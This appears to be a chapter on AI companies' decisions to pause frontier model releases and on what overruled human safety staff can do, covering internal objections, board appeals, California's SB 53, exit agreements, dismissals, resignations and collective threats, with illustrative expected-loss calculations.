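Preparing for a delay can change the decision itself. Suppose a pause would cost an unprepared company 40 and a prepared one 15, because the prepared company has promised customers less and kept some cash. Preparation costs 1. As before, a pause removes half the risk of a loss of 1,000. If the risk turns out to be 5 percent:

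| | Expected loss if it continues | Expected loss if it pauses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 50 | 40 + 25 = 65 | Continue |
| Prepared | 50 | 15 + 25 = 40 | Pause |

If the risk turns out to be 5 percent, the prepared company is better off by 10, before subtracting the cost of preparing. If the risk turns out to be 1 percent, both companies continue and the preparation was wasted. Preparing is therefore worth paying for if there is more than a 10 percent chance that the risk will turn out to be 5 percent.

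Anthropic could probably afford to delay a new model. It took in an average of about $8 billion every 90 days in the first half of 2026, and it would keep selling its existing models during the delay. It also has large reserves from its listing, although its commitments to buy computing power are much larger. Its executives might worry more about missing a forecast. Anthropic could reduce that problem by telling investors in advance that its forecasts allow for a delay.

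A cash reserve cannot make up for a lead lost to a rival. For Executive B, a pause would cause a loss of 10 and prevent an expected loss of only 5. If most of that 10 is money, preparation might reduce it to below 5, and B would pause. If most of it is the advantage a rival would gain, B would continue however much cash the company had set aside.

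## What safety staff can do when they are overruled

If executives reject a safety researcher's call for a pause, the researcher can keep objecting inside the company, appeal to the board, report to a regulator, warn the public or resign. Each step usually has more serious consequences for the employee than the one before. Objecting in a meeting may annoy a manager, but an employee who resigns gives up a salary, unvested shares and access to the models.

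### Objecting inside the company

Internal objections sometimes work. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. Objections have worked less well when staff wanted resources rather than a delay, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find a way within four years to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

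OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power was also ambiguous. If the company had 100 units in 2023 and 400 two years later, 20 percent of the original amount would be only 5 percent of the later total. An executive could say that 20 units kept the promise, while a researcher who had expected 20 percent of the later total would see a large cut.

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that within weeks Altman announced he would lead a new safety committee with the same responsibilities.

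Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern in technology companies. Executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team and cut its funding, some of its members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and says its work is everyone's responsibility. Spreading safety staff across the company can bring them closer to the products, but leaves nobody in charge of defending their budget.

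A dispute over research budgets can affect later decisions about pausing. A company that underfunds safety research would gain less from the time a pause provides, so its executives have another reason not to pause.

### Appealing to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, wrote a memo about OpenAI's security and sent it to the directors after a major security incident. According to his account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

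OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal. The company had accused him of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

In a letter to OpenAI later that year, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, US senators asked how employees could report concerns and "to whom those channels report". The second question matters because a hotline run by an executive's own staff is little use to someone complaining about that executive.

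California's SB 53, the state law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives overruled safety staff some recourse. The largest developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, must send them monthly updates, and must pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter. If a company does only the minimum, directors see a report about six weeks after it is made, on average. An employee who wants to stop next week's launch would therefore have to contact a director personally.

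### Reporting to a regulator

SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to punish safety staff for certain reports, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The protection depends on who receives the information:

| Recipient | Protected by SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes |
| A member of the safety staff with authority to investigate | Yes |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
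| An outside AI safety organisation | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not have qualified. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the government or a supervisor, but a company can take a large risk without breaking any law.

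SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It doesn't set a minimum probability for a substantial danger, so a researcher may consider a 5 percent risk substantial when an executive does not, and neither can be certain what a court would decide.

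If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and job applicants as well as employees. They can also protect someone who goes public, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. California's law does not protect safety staff who go public.

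There is little evidence yet of what these reports achieve. California's attorney general doesn't have to publish his first yearly summary until 2027. He sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October 2026, around the time the Federal Trade Commission began investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both inquiries followed a series of public incidents, so they might have begun without any report from an employee.

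### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose a great deal of money by criticising the company. That May, Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage OpenAI or risk losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned over safety, refused to sign, though he said the equity at stake was about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

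Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Within days the company withdrew the threat and released most former employees from their promises. Anthropic had put similar promises in some severance agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

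A threat to vested equity can deter criticism even if the company never carries it out. If an employee with $2 million in vested shares sees a 5 percent chance of losing them, criticism has an expected cost of $100,000. The employee bears that whole cost, although the public would benefit from the warning.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted in full. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. It asked companies for four commitments:

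- They would not ban criticism over risks or punish it by withholding vested financial benefits.
- They would let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against employees who made confidential information about risks public after other methods had failed.

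OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Companies have reasons to resist the fourth commitment, since an employee could be mistaken about the danger and a published description of a model's weaknesses might help attackers or rivals. But without some version of it, the executives who overruled an employee also decide whether the public can hear the evidence.

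Staff can still express opinions publicly without revealing confidential details. The Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon when he resigned. The hundreds of people who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition were protected by their numbers, but the petition called for an industry-wide slowdown, which an employer can tolerate more easily than a demand that it stop alone.

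### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Mikita Balesni had also taken part in that investigation.

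OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company called the conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about raising safety concerns.

The three replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Their account and the company's could both be true if OpenAI had a clear written policy that staff and managers had not been following closely. The company could then have had a formal reason to dismiss people who honestly believed their conduct was normal.

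California law probably doesn't protect safety staff who take their concerns to private safety groups. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that state law protects reports to the government or within the company, but he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private groups. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect them, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the employees involved.

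At least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. If it could have helped an attacker, OpenAI had a good reason to restrict it. But outside groups often have expertise that a regulator lacks, and safety staff may need to consult them before they know whether there is anything to report. The dismissals make such conversations more dangerous for the staff who remain. Approved channels with short reply deadlines would protect the company's secrets without leaving staff to guess what they may share.

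### Resigning

A departing employee can speak more freely about a company's culture but must usually still keep its secrets. David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He gave his reasons for leaving in The Atlantic.

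Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this approach was becoming too dangerous as its models grew more capable. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

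According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), a company spokesperson replied that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures might provide some of the layers Robinson wants, but most do not address his complaint about the pace of launches.

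His essay appeared two days after OpenAI's September pause ended. He might have left even if the company had held more pauses of that kind, because he objected to how it works between them.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. At METR he can examine several companies without depending on any of them for promotion, but an evaluator has less influence than an employee over how a company builds its next model.

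### Bengio's appeal and the case for staying

In an open letter on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to resign. Bengio (2026) argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of "making the next model easier to ship". He says he used to play down the risks of his own research because he wanted to continue it, and he fears that others are doing the same.

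Bengio wants some of these people to join LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has an interest in recruiting staff for it, but he can also offer them another way to work on the problem.

He writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, that is a threshold of zero, and someone who holds it should oppose every frontier training run. An employee with a threshold of 2 percent may have useful work to do inside a company, such as reducing the risk of its next model from 3 percent to 1 percent.

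Bengio accepts that employees have real reasons to stay, especially their information and resources. Korbak, Wang and Balesni make this case more strongly, even though OpenAI had just fired them. They write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else" and should be free to work on them with outside experts. Evan Hubinger, who shares many of Coxon's fears, has stayed at Anthropic.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, imagined a company that mostly ignores the danger but employs about ten people who take it seriously. They couldn't make the company adopt burdensome precautions, but they could introduce ones that needed few resources and caused their colleagues little trouble. If they all left, the company might not take even those precautions.

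Coxon told Time that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Such people could be following Shlegeris's advice or engaging in the motivated reasoning that Bengio describes. One test of which it is would be whether they can name a recent decision that would have gone differently without them, and another is whether they decided in advance what would make them leave.

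### How resignations change the company

Suppose a company has ten safety staff with risk thresholds of 1 percent, 2 percent and so on up to 10 percent. The median is 5.5 percent. If the four people with thresholds of 4 percent or below resign, the median of the remaining six is 7.5 percent.

| | Before | After four resign |
|---|---|---|
| Median threshold | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Risk above which somebody objects | 1% | 5% |
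| Staff who object at a risk of 4.5% | 4 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
| Staff who object at a risk of 7.5% | 7 of 10 | 3 of 6 |

If the risk rises by half a percentage point a month, the first objection now comes eight months later, and it takes four months longer for half the team to object. An executive who hears no complaints at a risk of 4.5 percent may think the latest model is safer than the last one, when in fact the people who would have complained have left.

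The company can undo this effect by hiring equally cautious replacements, but that becomes harder if cautious people follow Bengio's advice and refuse to apply. The effect also matters less if executives were already ignoring the four who left, though those four might still have noticed dangers that others missed.

Resignations can also draw political attention that internal objections rarely get. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Dismissals can have a similar effect. Congressman Greg Casar responded to the dismissals at OpenAI by saying he would send the company a demand for transparency.

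To compare the two effects, suppose that each pause prevents an expected harm of 25, as in the case of Executive A. If the four employees stay, they make a pause 10 percentage points more likely at each of four launches a year. Leaving aside the cost of pausing, they prevent:

4 × 0.1 × 25 = 10

If they resign publicly, they make a new law 2 percentage points more likely. The law would prevent the same amount of harm at each of 20 launches across the industry:

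0.02 × 20 × 25 = 10

In this example, staying for a year and leaving are equally good. Staying is better for someone whose approval is required for a launch, because they may affect far more than 10 percent of decisions. Leaving is better for someone executives no longer consult but the public would listen to.

The case for resigning also weakens as more people leave, because the tenth resignation in a season gets less press coverage than the first, unless the ten leave together. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date quickly when companies train new models every few months, while those who stay can still speak out later. But if they wait, the danger may arrive before they decide to go.

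### Threatening to leave together

Employees have more power as a group, but they disagree about how to use it. Mills found that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The petition for tools to slow AI had 394 signatories from OpenAI, a large group but far from the whole company. In the example of the ten safety staff, a risk of 5.5 percent would divide them equally, and people who build or sell models may have higher thresholds.

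A threat to leave can therefore support either side. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used one to bring Altman back against the board's wishes. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on a military AI project, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it was a small part of Google's business, so giving it up cost far less than a long pause would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

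Safety staff could agree in advance to resign together if, for example, their company released a model that an outside evaluator had judged too dangerous. If the executives backed down, nobody would have to leave and the company would keep its most cautious people. Otherwise, it would lose them all at once. The threat would be strongest if engineers who train the models joined the agreement, because the company could not easily build its next model without them.
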